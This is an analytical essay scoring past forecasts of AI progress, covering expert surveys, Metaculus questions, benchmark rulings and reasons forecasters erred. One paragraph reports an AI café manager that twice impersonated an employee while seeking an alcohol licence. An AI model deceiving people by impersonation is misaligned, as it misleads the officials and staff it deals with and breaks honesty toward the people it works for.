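In August he gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling mistakes, and their dates would presumably become later if METR's estimate turned out to be too high.

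Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind too. His interviews had done a lot to spread the more pessimistic view in 2025, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In July, Wiblin had decided that OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem didn't affect his dates, and he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics by then.

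Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, published by Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. He may also have shortened his forecast, since an earlier episode of Patel's podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu was called *AGI is still 30 years away*. Two other well-known sceptics, Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, once thought that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was possible at all, but by 2025 they put it at about ten years.

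Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that Erdil considers benchmarks a less reliable guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs than Lifland does. Their disagreement isn't mainly about how fast test scores will rise. Someone with Erdil's view can reasonably keep a late date for general AI even as AI passes more tests.

The evidence that would change such a person's mind is still weak. Wiblin describes a Stockholm café with two human baristas and an AI manager called Mona. Mona found an electricity supplier and usually remembers to order the food, but it bought 120 eggs even though the café can't cook them, and it twice impersonated an employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin says he would change his expected dates a lot if an AI-run shop began to make money in competition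 with human managers.

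## Which forecasts were too slow, which too fast, and how far the scoring can be trusted

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when general AI will arrive, but many narrower forecasts can now be checked. The most useful set is from the 2016 survey, which asked about 32 tasks in fixed wording before anyone knew which would be easy. Its respondents did fairly well on average, and Metaculus forecasters showed no overall bias on a later set of questions, but in both cases errors in opposite directions offset each other.

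### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

Levermore scored the survey in February 2023, using the answers of respondents who had given dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he compared what AI had publicly done by then with what respondents had expected to be feasible by February 2022. He judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, while respondents had expected about nine.

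To calculate the Brier score, Levermore used the probability respondents gave for the latest date that had already passed. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and only the three-year date had passed, he counted their forecast as 10%. The average score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to everything. He then tried changing the dates.

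| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

His summary gives the first figure as 0.26, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Moving all the dates earlier or later made the score worse, so respondents had judged the overall pace up to 2023 about right.

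They were much worse at judging which tasks AI would do first. Six tasks account for about 70% of the total penalty, because respondents had given each only a 10% chance and Levermore judged that AI had done them all. Five involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that have no definite answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The sixth was recreating a filmed scene from a new angle.

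Respondents had also given at least even odds to eight tasks, but AI had done only four of them. The other four were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning half the Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper described the same pattern in 2023, writing on their blog Planned Obsolescence that language and programming had advanced faster than the survey predicted, and games and robotics more slowly.

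Levermore took the poor score of the shuffled dates as slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the result was unusually bad. The average score over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27. It is more revealing to compare the survey with a forecaster who expected nine of the 32 tasks to happen but didn't know which ones, and so gave each a 28% chance. That forecaster would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than the survey's 0.21, so nearly all the credit for the survey's score comes from getting the total right.

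### The ten-year forecasts

Levermore checked the forecasts too early to score the 15 tasks with a median date ten years away. That date passed in mid-2026. The ten-year period has now also ended for the forecasts of respondents who gave probabilities instead of dates. AI Impacts lists both sets of forecasts.

| Task with a ten-year median | Chance by mid-2026, from the other respondents | Ruling | Evidence |
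|---|---|---|---|
| Recreate a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | Met | Levermore's ruling; Alexander dates it to 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 65% | Met | Whisper in 2022, and later tests in noise |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | Met, but disputed | Codex in 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Met | ChatGPT in 2022 |
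| Answer questions with no definite answer | 40% | Met | ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Explain a program's moves in any game | 30% | Met | ChatGPT's explanations of chess and Scrabble moves |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km in a city | 30% | Feasible | A robot's half-marathon in April 2026 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Probably met | Agent57 in 2020, against testers with little practice |
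| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Not met | No well-publicised success |
| Translate a new language learned from subtitled films | 30% | Open | Unmet in 2023; laboratories rarely restrict training data this way |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | Open | Unmet in 2023; needs a blind test with expert listeners |
| Match a novice at a random game after 10 minutes | 25% | Open | Unmet in 2023; needs a test on games chosen at random |
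| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | Open | Unmet in 2023; fame affects the charts as well as quality |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 60% | Open | Unmet in 2023; needs a test with experienced listeners |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | Open | Unmet in 2023; needs a purpose-built test |

No robot seems to have run the race, so the ruling on it is about what a laboratory could do. The ruling on filmed scenes depends on the survey's full wording. Levermore's table lists this task as "Generate video from a photograph", but respondents were asked about a system that watches a short video and then shows the same scene from a substantially different angle.

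A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so for these 15 tasks only the number that became feasible is informative. Respondents who gave dates should have expected seven or eight to be feasible by mid-2026. At least seven were, and probably eight. Another six are still open. Levermore ruled against them nearly four years ago, so counting them as failures would be a mistake. If AI can now do all six, the total is 14, and respondents were much too cautious.

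The respondents who gave probabilities can be scored on all 32 tasks. Their median answers add up to about 13 tasks done by mid-2026. AI had done at least 14 by then: six of the seven clear successes above, the race, translation, poker, sorting, grouping images, answering factual questions, writing school essays, and the Putnam competition. Twelve tasks are still open.

Even so, this group's Brier score, where lower is better, is poor: about 0.26 if AI can do none of the 12 open tasks and 0.42 if it can do them all. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The worst misses were the Putnam, which these respondents gave a 5% chance, and Angry Birds, which they gave 90%. The Putnam was counted as achieved even though DeepSeek's model did not sit the exam under contest conditions. Reversing that ruling would lower the group's best possible score to 0.23, slightly better than answering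 50% every time.

### Asking again in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey from June to August 2022 with almost identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In June 2023, Alexander compared the two sets of answers and was far less impressed with the second.

AI had already done some of the tasks that respondents were asked about in 2022. Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent thought AI would not play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Respondents also expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in 2025, four years after Codex was released.

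AI Impacts had kept the old tasks so that the surveys would match, which may have misled respondents into assuming that a question about the future couldn't be about something that had already happened. But Alexander found a good control. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and his judges ruled that it met five more milestones. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, about as long as other tasks that sounded hard.

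Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. "About six years" means "hard, but researchers are getting there". If everyone did this, the dates predicted in 2022 would be six years later than those predicted in 2016. If respondents had real dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would be the same. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

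If he is right, the first survey scored well partly by luck, because respondents in 2016 put tasks of medium difficulty five to ten years away and language models happened to arrive in that period. This fits the earlier finding that respondents got the total right without knowing which tasks would come first. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected tasks to happen and the actual order.

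His score for the second survey is too harsh, though. He counted nine tasks that came earlier than the median forecast and none that came later, but every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or after, so no task could have been late by June 2023. Better evidence that the forecasts were too slow is that eight of the nine tasks came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance. If the forecasts were calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever come that early.

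His tables are also inconsistent. He counted transcription and the filmed scene as done when he graded the 2016 survey, but as not done when he graded the 2022 survey. Counting them consistently would make the 2022 survey look slightly worse.

As of December 2026, the forecasts made in 2022 have a more mixed record. AI reached the translation and Putnam milestones two or three years before the median date of 2027, and the 5-kilometre race became feasible at least six years before the median of 2032. The forecast dates for Angry Birds (2024) and StarCraft (2025) have passed with no well-publicised AI win against the best players. The 2022 respondents' forecast for the Putnam was much closer than that of the 2016 respondents, whose median was 2051.

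The October 2023 survey came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but forecasts for individual tasks moved little. Grace and colleagues found that dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that a 2019 survey also found earlier dates for several near-term milestones than in 2016. AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 survey reworded many of the questions, so it's hard to tell how much opinions changed between 2016 and 2022.

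The 2023 survey added seven tasks, and the forecast for one of them has already proved much too late. That task gave the system a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Problems, and required it to solve one without further human input. Respondents thought this had a 50% chance of being feasible in 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI's release of October 2026 probably meets the description, since the company said that people had given the model almost no guidance beyond a single prompt. A strict judge might insist on a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician guided the model on that one. On the ordinary reading, the task was done three years after the survey, about 24 years earlier than forecast.

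The same respondents expected it to take 17 years for a robot to be able to wire a new house and 19 for AI to be able to research and write a good machine learning paper. They gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments. The website forecast also looks a little late, because AI could handle much longer software tasks by 2026. The other two are still unresolved.

### Benchmarks and everything else

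Prieto's study of Metaculus forecasts also found errors that cancelled out. The study began with 111 questions, whose deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto scored the Metaculus forecast as it stood when each question closed.

| Type of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power | Forecasts too high |
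| Number of research papers | Forecasts too high |
| Economic measures | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

Forecasts that were too high were usually far too high, with the result landing below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto looked for near misses, such as a paper that broke a record the day before the deadline, and found none among the biggest errors. MATH's first year, when Minerva appeared on the last possible day, was therefore unusual.

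Prieto was cautious about concluding that AI does surprisingly well on tests and surprisingly little elsewhere, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. The computing questions were mostly about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations, and some of the best machines on it don't have graphics chips. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Forecasts about computing for AI itself may instead have been too low. Both groups in the XPT expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, which Cotra and Piper considered a large underestimate.

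Accuracy was also modest. About 70% of the forecasts beat a baseline that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was well below that for similar questions on other subjects. Metaculus staff objected that this comparison was a little unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known. Forecasts with longer horizons or fewer participants did not do noticeably worse.

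Results on yes-or-no questions look similar. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, which covered 1,373 Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on questions in general and by 0.88 on AI questions. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site's questions about it may be harder.

The more recent results are mixed. Forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks overall, but they underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel again underestimated AI progress on hard programming problems, and its forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 will probably also prove too low.

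### Deciding what happened

All of these scores depend on somebody's rulings. For the survey, the most disputed tasks were writing school essays and writing simple Python code.

The essay task required a history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". In early 2023 Levermore ruled that AI had not done this. He had found a teacher who marked two ChatGPT history essays at 9 out of 20 or lower, and he reasoned that somebody would have reported it if AI essays were getting top marks. Alexander disagreed, because essays seemed to be what people used ChatGPT for. A test of Microsoft's Bing chatbot later convinced Levermore that AI could do the task, but the chatbot had come out just after his cut-off.

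If he had counted the task as met, the survey's score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24. His method treated the forecast as a 10% chance, so the penalty is 0.01 if the task is unmet and 0.81 if it is met. Averaged over 32 tasks, that difference of 0.80 adds 0.025 to the score.

The essay forecast also shows that a single survey can contain several forecasts of the same thing, so critics and admirers can both quote it accurately. Respondents who gave dates predicted 2023, which was exactly right, as Alexander said. Those who gave probabilities thought there was only a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2026. Grace and colleagues' combined figure was 9.6 years, or early 2026, about three years too late.

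The dispute about the Python task was whether a system that has read many sorting programs in training can count as "given only" a specification and examples. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that it can't, but Levermore took the phrase to mean what the user supplies after training. On Stein-Perlman's stricter reading, the score would improve to 0.19, because respondents had given the task a low chance of being achieved.

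The survey's score therefore ranges from 0.19 to 0.24, depending on these two rulings. That range is about as wide as the gap in score between the actual forecasts and a version in which everything takes 20% longer, so Levermore's evidence that respondents had the pace right is weaker than it appears in his table. Another copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), gives the score as 0.19. By then he had changed his mind about two other tasks, ruling that AI could explain its moves in games and that it had not beaten the best StarCraft players. Only the first change affected the score, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores the same either way.

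#### "Feasible" and "done"

The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do if it chose to, but judges can usually see only what laboratories have done and announced. Levermore counted only public results and expected this to make his total too low.

The StarCraft forecast is hard to score. DeepMind's AlphaStar never reliably beat the very best players, but to make the games fairer, DeepMind had limited how fast it could act, and the survey set no such limit. One reader argued that an unrestricted version would probably beat anyone, and that DeepMind could easily have trained another network to read the screen, as the question required. If so, the task was feasible by about 2020 and the forecast was accurate. DeepMind moved on to other work, so the reader's claim remains untested.

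The same problem affects Angry Birds, LEGO and the open tasks in the table of ten-year forecasts. A company might be able to do any of them within a year but have no reason to try. Forecasts for neglected tasks therefore tend to look too optimistic, and forecasts are easier to judge when companies compete over the task.

#### Conditions

Whether a forecast was too high or too low can depend on which tools a system is allowed to use. The eligible MATH score in 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast. GPT-4 scored 84.3%, well above the forecast, but it did so after the deadline and by running code, which the ban on calculators ruled out.

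That ban was easy to miss because it was in a comment below the Metaculus question, posted in early 2022. One reader saw nothing in the question's text that ruled the result out and asked why it didn't count. The ban was sensible, since the people who took the test for comparison had no calculators either, but some forecasters may have been predicting the score on a test without it.

### Deciding which forecasts to count

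Some forecasts are never resolved, such as the two on the cancelled Winograd contests. Prieto used only the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved clearly, and the other 42 could show a different pattern. Questions with distant deadlines are the most likely to be missing, and they would best test whether people can forecast far ahead.

Choosing milestones in hindsight causes a bigger bias. The Metaculus essay on AI milestones took five of its nine subjects from a tweet in which Miles Brundage listed things that AI had recently become good at. A list like that can't include a milestone that is late. The essay added four subjects that AI had not yet mastered, which reduced the bias. It counted two surprises, one partial surprise, three non-surprises and three that were too early to call. But its author admitted setting no threshold for "surprise" in advance. For pictures, the only sign of surprise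 was that a predicted date had moved closer.

This is why the 2016 survey deserves so much attention despite its vague wording. AI Impacts chose all 32 tasks beforehand, so Angry Birds, which hardly anyone would include in a history of AI, counts as much as essay writing. A record compiled from famous achievements would show far more underprediction.

#### One expert as the field

Journalists often quote one person's surprise as though everybody had shared it. Cotra and Piper quote Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away and who found recent progress terrifying. They rightly call such quotations "anecdata". As they note, Hofstadter had long been among those predicting slow progress, so he was bound to be more surprised than most.

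The ten-year forecast for Go, mainly from Rémi Coulom, has the same weakness. The evidence on protein structure is not much better, although Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote down part of his forecast in advance.

#### Contaminated tests

If a model's training data includes the answers to a test, its score will be too high, and forecasters who predicted a lower score will seem to have underestimated AI. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, the programming test.

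There, however, the forecasters had predicted too high a score, so contamination would mean that they were even further off than they seem. The test's unfair problems would have had the opposite effect by holding scores down, and nobody has measured both flaws well enough to say what the score should have been.

#### One cause, many misses

The 2022 survey's errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT met all had the same cause. Respondents did not foresee a language model that could answer almost any question.

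ChatGPT also had a large effect on Levermore's score for the 2016 survey. Respondents had given only a 10% chance to three of the five milestones ChatGPT met: answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining moves in games. If OpenAI had released it a few months later, after his cut-off, and no other system had done those tasks first, the survey's score would have been about 0.14 instead of 0.21. Respondents would also have seemed too optimistic about the total number of milestones met.

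The same applies to the misses on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad, and to many of the mathematical results of 2026. Counting areas of AI that depend on different technology is safer. Language models, protein prediction, robot hands and self-driving cars are fairly separate, although all benefit from cheaper computing and better neural networks.

### The errors by capability

In the table below, "too slow" means that forecasters expected less progress than occurred. The evidence is strongest where several groups gave probabilities in advance and the result was clear, and weakest where the forecast was a remark or people disagree about what happened.

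| Capability | Typical forecast | Size of the error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Too slow | About 9 to 25 years | Strong on direction; the exact tasks are disputed |
| Competition mathematics | Too slow | MATH score four times the forecast after one year; superforecasters gave Olympiad gold 2.3% | Strong: several groups gave probabilities |
| Short programming tasks | Too slow | 3 to 5 years in the 2016 survey; a score expected in 2030 came within weeks | Fairly strong, despite the dispute over Python |
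| Protein structure | Too slow | 2 years for overall shape, at least 7 for fine detail | Weak: mainly one specialist |
| Go | Too slow | 8 years for the best-known forecast, little or none for some others | Weak: mostly remarks |
| StarCraft against a professional | Too slow | About 6 months | Moderate: one community forecast |
| Transcribing speech | About right, or too slow | Up to about 4 years | Moderate: few respondents and an uncertain date |
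| Translation | About right | Within about a year | Moderate: the date is a judgement |
| Robots running 5 km | About right, or too slow | Up to 2 years | Moderate: nobody has held the race |
| Pictures that match a description | Too fast | About 18 months after the end of 2023 | Moderate: depended on a strict judge |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Too fast | 7 percentage points | Weak: a flawed and contaminated test |
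| AI's help to experienced programmers in early 2025 | Too fast | Expected to save 24–39% of their time; cost them 19% more | Strong, but for only 16 programmers |
| Angry Birds | Too fast | At least 6 years | Strong up to 2022, weaker since |
| Folding laundry | Too fast | At least 4 or 5 years | Fairly strong: robots may now be close |
| Assembling any LEGO set | Too fast | About 2 years so far for the combined forecast | Weak: few laboratories have tried |
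| Self-driving cars, according to company leaders | Too fast | At least 3 years for a local service, more for wide use | Strong on direction, but leaders had reasons to exaggerate |
| Supercomputing power and numbers of papers | Too fast | Often outside the forecasters' likely range | Moderate, but a poor measure of AI progress |

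## Why forecasters erred in each direction

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress in language, mathematics and programming, and overestimated it in robotics and self-driving cars. General caution about technology doesn't explain the low forecasts. In the XPT, the superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. That was 32 times the actual amount, which the Forecasting Research Institute put at 0.01 million tonnes.

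The best evidence of why forecasters erred is what they wrote at the time. Steinhardt published the reasoning behind his forecasts for 2023, and the XPT teams summarised their arguments. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly reached through X and its newsletter, about AI progress in 2025, and a few dozen explained their answers. People inferred the other explanations after they knew the results, which makes those explanations easier to fit to the facts.

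### Staying close to the current score

Anchoring means staying too close to the first number one sees. When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, Hypermind's forecasters expected it to rise by only about six points by the following June. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that the site displayed current scores and guessed that this had lowered uninformed forecasters' answers. The site also limited the width of distributions, which would have added to the effect by leaving less room for a very high score.

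A low starting score can also mislead people who extend the trend, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the score starts at 7% and capability rises steadily, adding 1 to α(C − D) each year. The score rises to 17% after one year, then to 36%, 60% and 80% over the next three. A forecaster who saw the first gain of 10 points and added 10 more each year would expect 47% after four years instead of 80%.

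Anchoring doesn't fully explain the MATH forecasts. The same forecasters expected just over 50% by 2025, so they were willing to move a long way from 7%. The Samotsvety group used a different platform, with no limit on how wide a forecast could be, and its forecasts were also too low. The claim about the displayed scores is one participant's guess.

The 2025 survey's question about revenue provides better evidence of anchoring. Respondents saw a figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the OpenAI part was months out of date. According to Epoch AI, the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts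 for roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

A forecast can be too high even when it starts from an outdated, lower score. Some people in that survey worked from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%, yet the group's median forecast was too high.

### Leaving out sources of improvement

A forecaster can also list the ways a score might improve and add up the expected gains. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes how he and his research group did this for MATH in a one-hour session in July 2022, when the best score was Minerva's 50.3%.

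Some of the estimates came from simple scaling. The largest version of Minerva was 8.7 times the size of the next one down and scored 7 points higher. Earlier research suggested that Google had trained the underlying model on too little data for its size, and that fixing this would help about as much as making the model four times bigger. If the gain grows with the logarithm of size, the fix would add 7 × log 4 / log 8.7, or about 4.5 points, compared with Steinhardt's estimate of 4.

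A year later he estimated where the improvement had actually come from.

| Source of improvement | Points expected in July 2022 | Points estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| Extra training data that comes with a larger model | Not listed | 2 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
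| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better way of choosing among many solutions | 8, perhaps 25 | 0, because the result broke the contest's rules |

The last column adds up to 18 points. Steinhardt had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse in some respects. The record-setting version of GPT-4, for example, had 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of specialised training on mathematics, while Minerva had 26 billion.

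These omissions didn't make his MATH forecast too low. His median was 73%, and the result was 69.6%. He had also checked his list against other methods. For example, he assumed that progress would slow to 60% of its previous rate, and got 71%.

MMLU fits this explanation better. Steinhardt's median forecast was 82% and the result was 86.4%, mainly because GPT-4 was a bigger and better general model, a factor he thought he had slightly undervalued. Hypermind's forecasters seem to have left out much more, since their median of 72.5% was below what a combination of two existing systems should have scored. Google's Flan-PaLM had already scored 75.2% by October 2022.

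Forecasters' underestimate of first-year progress on MATH also looks like a failure to add up the gains from separate improvements. Minerva combined several, and taking the most common answer from many attempts added almost 17 points by itself, nearly three times the total gain forecasters had expected. This explanation is an inference, since there is no record of most of those forecasters trying to list the possible improvements.

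### Underestimating computing power and money

Language models tend to improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. Multiplying the growth in computing power by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in "effective" computing, which a forecaster can extrapolate without knowing what the next model will look like.

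Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power behind leading models grew 3.6 times a year and that its efficiency tripled each year. Over five years, growth in computing power multiplies effective computing by about 600 and efficiency gains multiply it by about 240, for a combined increase of roughly 150,000 times. Someone who expected the same growth in computing power but efficiency gains of only 30% a year would have predicted an increase of about 2,200 times.

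Cotra made that mistake in her 2020 model. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but she greatly underestimated how quickly efficiency would improve. She had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition programs, then lowered her estimate further because she thought efficiency probably improved faster on narrow tests than in AI generally. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the test in that study.

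The XPT superforecasters' median forecast for the computing cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which was already too low by 2023, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Their forecasts for later years implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Many of them had estimated current costs and applied what Hadshar calls "a modest multiplier". Some used hardware price data so old that they unknowingly predicted higher prices than companies were already paying.

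The evidence for this explanation is unusually good because it comes partly from what the teams wrote, but it doesn't prove that poor forecasts of spending caused the poor forecasts of test scores. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions, and they may not have connected spending with test scores. AlphaFold 2 improved mostly because of its new design, and computing power had little to do with it. Metaculus forecasters made the opposite error about the world's top supercomputers, expecting more computing power than they turned out to have.

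### Assuming that a task needs general understanding

Several people expected a task to remain difficult for AI because a person would need broad understanding to do it. Vitor thought drawing five odd scenes correctly was nearly as hard as building human-level AI, and Levesque hoped a program couldn't answer his questions about trophies and suitcases from word statistics alone. AI passed both tests while still failing at similar tasks, so a narrower ability was enough to pass.

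Many respondents to the 2025 survey made a related mistake when asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The rating would go up if a model either helped experts invent a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. These respondents argued that models couldn't invent anything truly new, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but they gave too little weight to the second condition, which was easier to meet. The median forecast was only 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

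Here the respondents' written comments support the explanation. Vitor also gave his reasons before the result. For most of the 2016 survey's language tasks, nobody knows whether respondents thought the tasks required general understanding or chose a number of years that sounded right.

### Missing results and expecting secrecy

Some forecasters didn't know what AI could already do. Most XPT superforecasters apparently hadn't heard of Minerva when they made their first forecasts for MATH, and respondents to the 2022 survey thought some tasks were years away when AI had already done them. Steinhardt says the superforecasters may have run out of time, and the experts may have looked better only because they had seen the news. But the superforecasters' forecasts still looked too low after they had caught up on the news and revised them.

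Other forecasters expected companies to withhold high scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the 2025 survey underestimated those scores.

This was probably a minor cause. OpenAI had the same motive to play down its models' risks in cybersecurity and in acting without human control, yet it raised its risk ratings in both areas, which respondents had given a 60% and a 65% chance of happening. Secrecy also can't explain the misses on MATH or the Olympiad, because companies were eager to announce those results.

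### Why robots and cars took longer

The best-known explanation for the slow progress of robots is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make a computer do well at draughts or intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Evolution had refined those abilities over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer and feels hard.

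Moravec's paradox fits the 2016 survey, whose respondents expected AI to fold laundry about 45 years before it produced publishable theorems. It doesn't fit seeing or hearing, which are also ancient abilities, because AI learned to label photographs and transcribe speech fairly early. Robots have now outrun people too, so the paradox now applies mostly to tasks done with the hands.

A shortage of data may explain that better. Language models could learn from text already on the web, but no similar collection records how hard fingers press on a shirt as it slips. A robot can practise running in a simulation, but cloth is much harder to simulate accurately, so companies often have to pay people to guide robot arms through the job.

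The harder problem for self-driving cars is rare failures, not a lack of data, since companies have recorded enormous amounts of ordinary driving. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles has a 90% chance of completing a 10-mile demonstration without one. But a fleet of 3,600 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would make 3,600 dangerous mistakes a day. Even at one mistake per million miles, the fleet would make one about every three days. A good demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a company can sell the service.

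Failures matter much less in mathematics. A commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* pointed out that a failed attempt at a proof does no harm and the system can try again, which is true of few real-world jobs. OpenAI failed on about 90% of the problems it tried before its October 2026 release, a failure rate that would shut down a taxi service, but the release was still a success.

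Company leaders' incentives to promise early dates could explain their overly optimistic forecasts for self-driving cars, but not all the forecasting errors. Researchers in the 2016 survey were also too optimistic about laundry robots and AI that plays Angry Birds, though they were selling neither.

Almost all of these explanations for overprediction are inferences made afterwards. One exception is SWE-bench Verified, where people said they expected a high score because the tasks suited reasoning models, companies were working hard to improve their scores, and scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and isn't sure why the score fell short.

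### Can one cause explain both kinds of error?

Three explanations cover both fast and slow progress. One is that AI improves quickly where a computer can easily check success, as Hilton argued about mathematics. The others are that it improves quickly where training data is plentiful, and that it improves quickly at whatever large laboratories choose to work on.

These factors explain progress, but they explain a forecasting error only if the forecaster overlooked them or misjudged their importance. Forecasters in 2014 already knew, for example, that a computer could tell who had won a game of Go. The ease of checking results can therefore explain why they expected milestones later than they happened only if they underestimated how much it would help.

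| Case | Typical forecast | Can a computer check success? | Plenty of data? | Did large laboratories try hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Too slow | Yes | Yes, from self-play | Yes |
| Competition and research mathematics | Too slow | Often | Partly | Yes |
| Protein structure | Too slow | Yes, for known structures | Enough | Yes |
| Answering open-ended questions | Too slow | No | Yes | Yes, through general language models |
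| Translation | About right | Only roughly | Yes, for major languages | Yes |
| Angry Birds | Too fast | Yes | A program can make its own by playing | No |
| Folding laundry | Too fast | Partly | No | Only recently |
| Self-driving cars | Too fast | Partly, since serious failures are rare | Yes for ordinary driving, no for rare events | Yes |

Checkability explains the results well for Go, mathematics and short programs, but not for Angry Birds, where the game itself gives the score and people still kept winning for years. Hilton mentions other obstacles that might apply here, such as finding good moves to learn from in the first place. Checkability also doesn't explain the progress in translation. No computer could reliably judge a translation in 2018, yet Microsoft's system, which had learned from a large supply of human translations, was already close to professionals on Chinese news.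 ChatGPT's answers to open-ended questions were hard to check too, and they came earlier than survey respondents expected.

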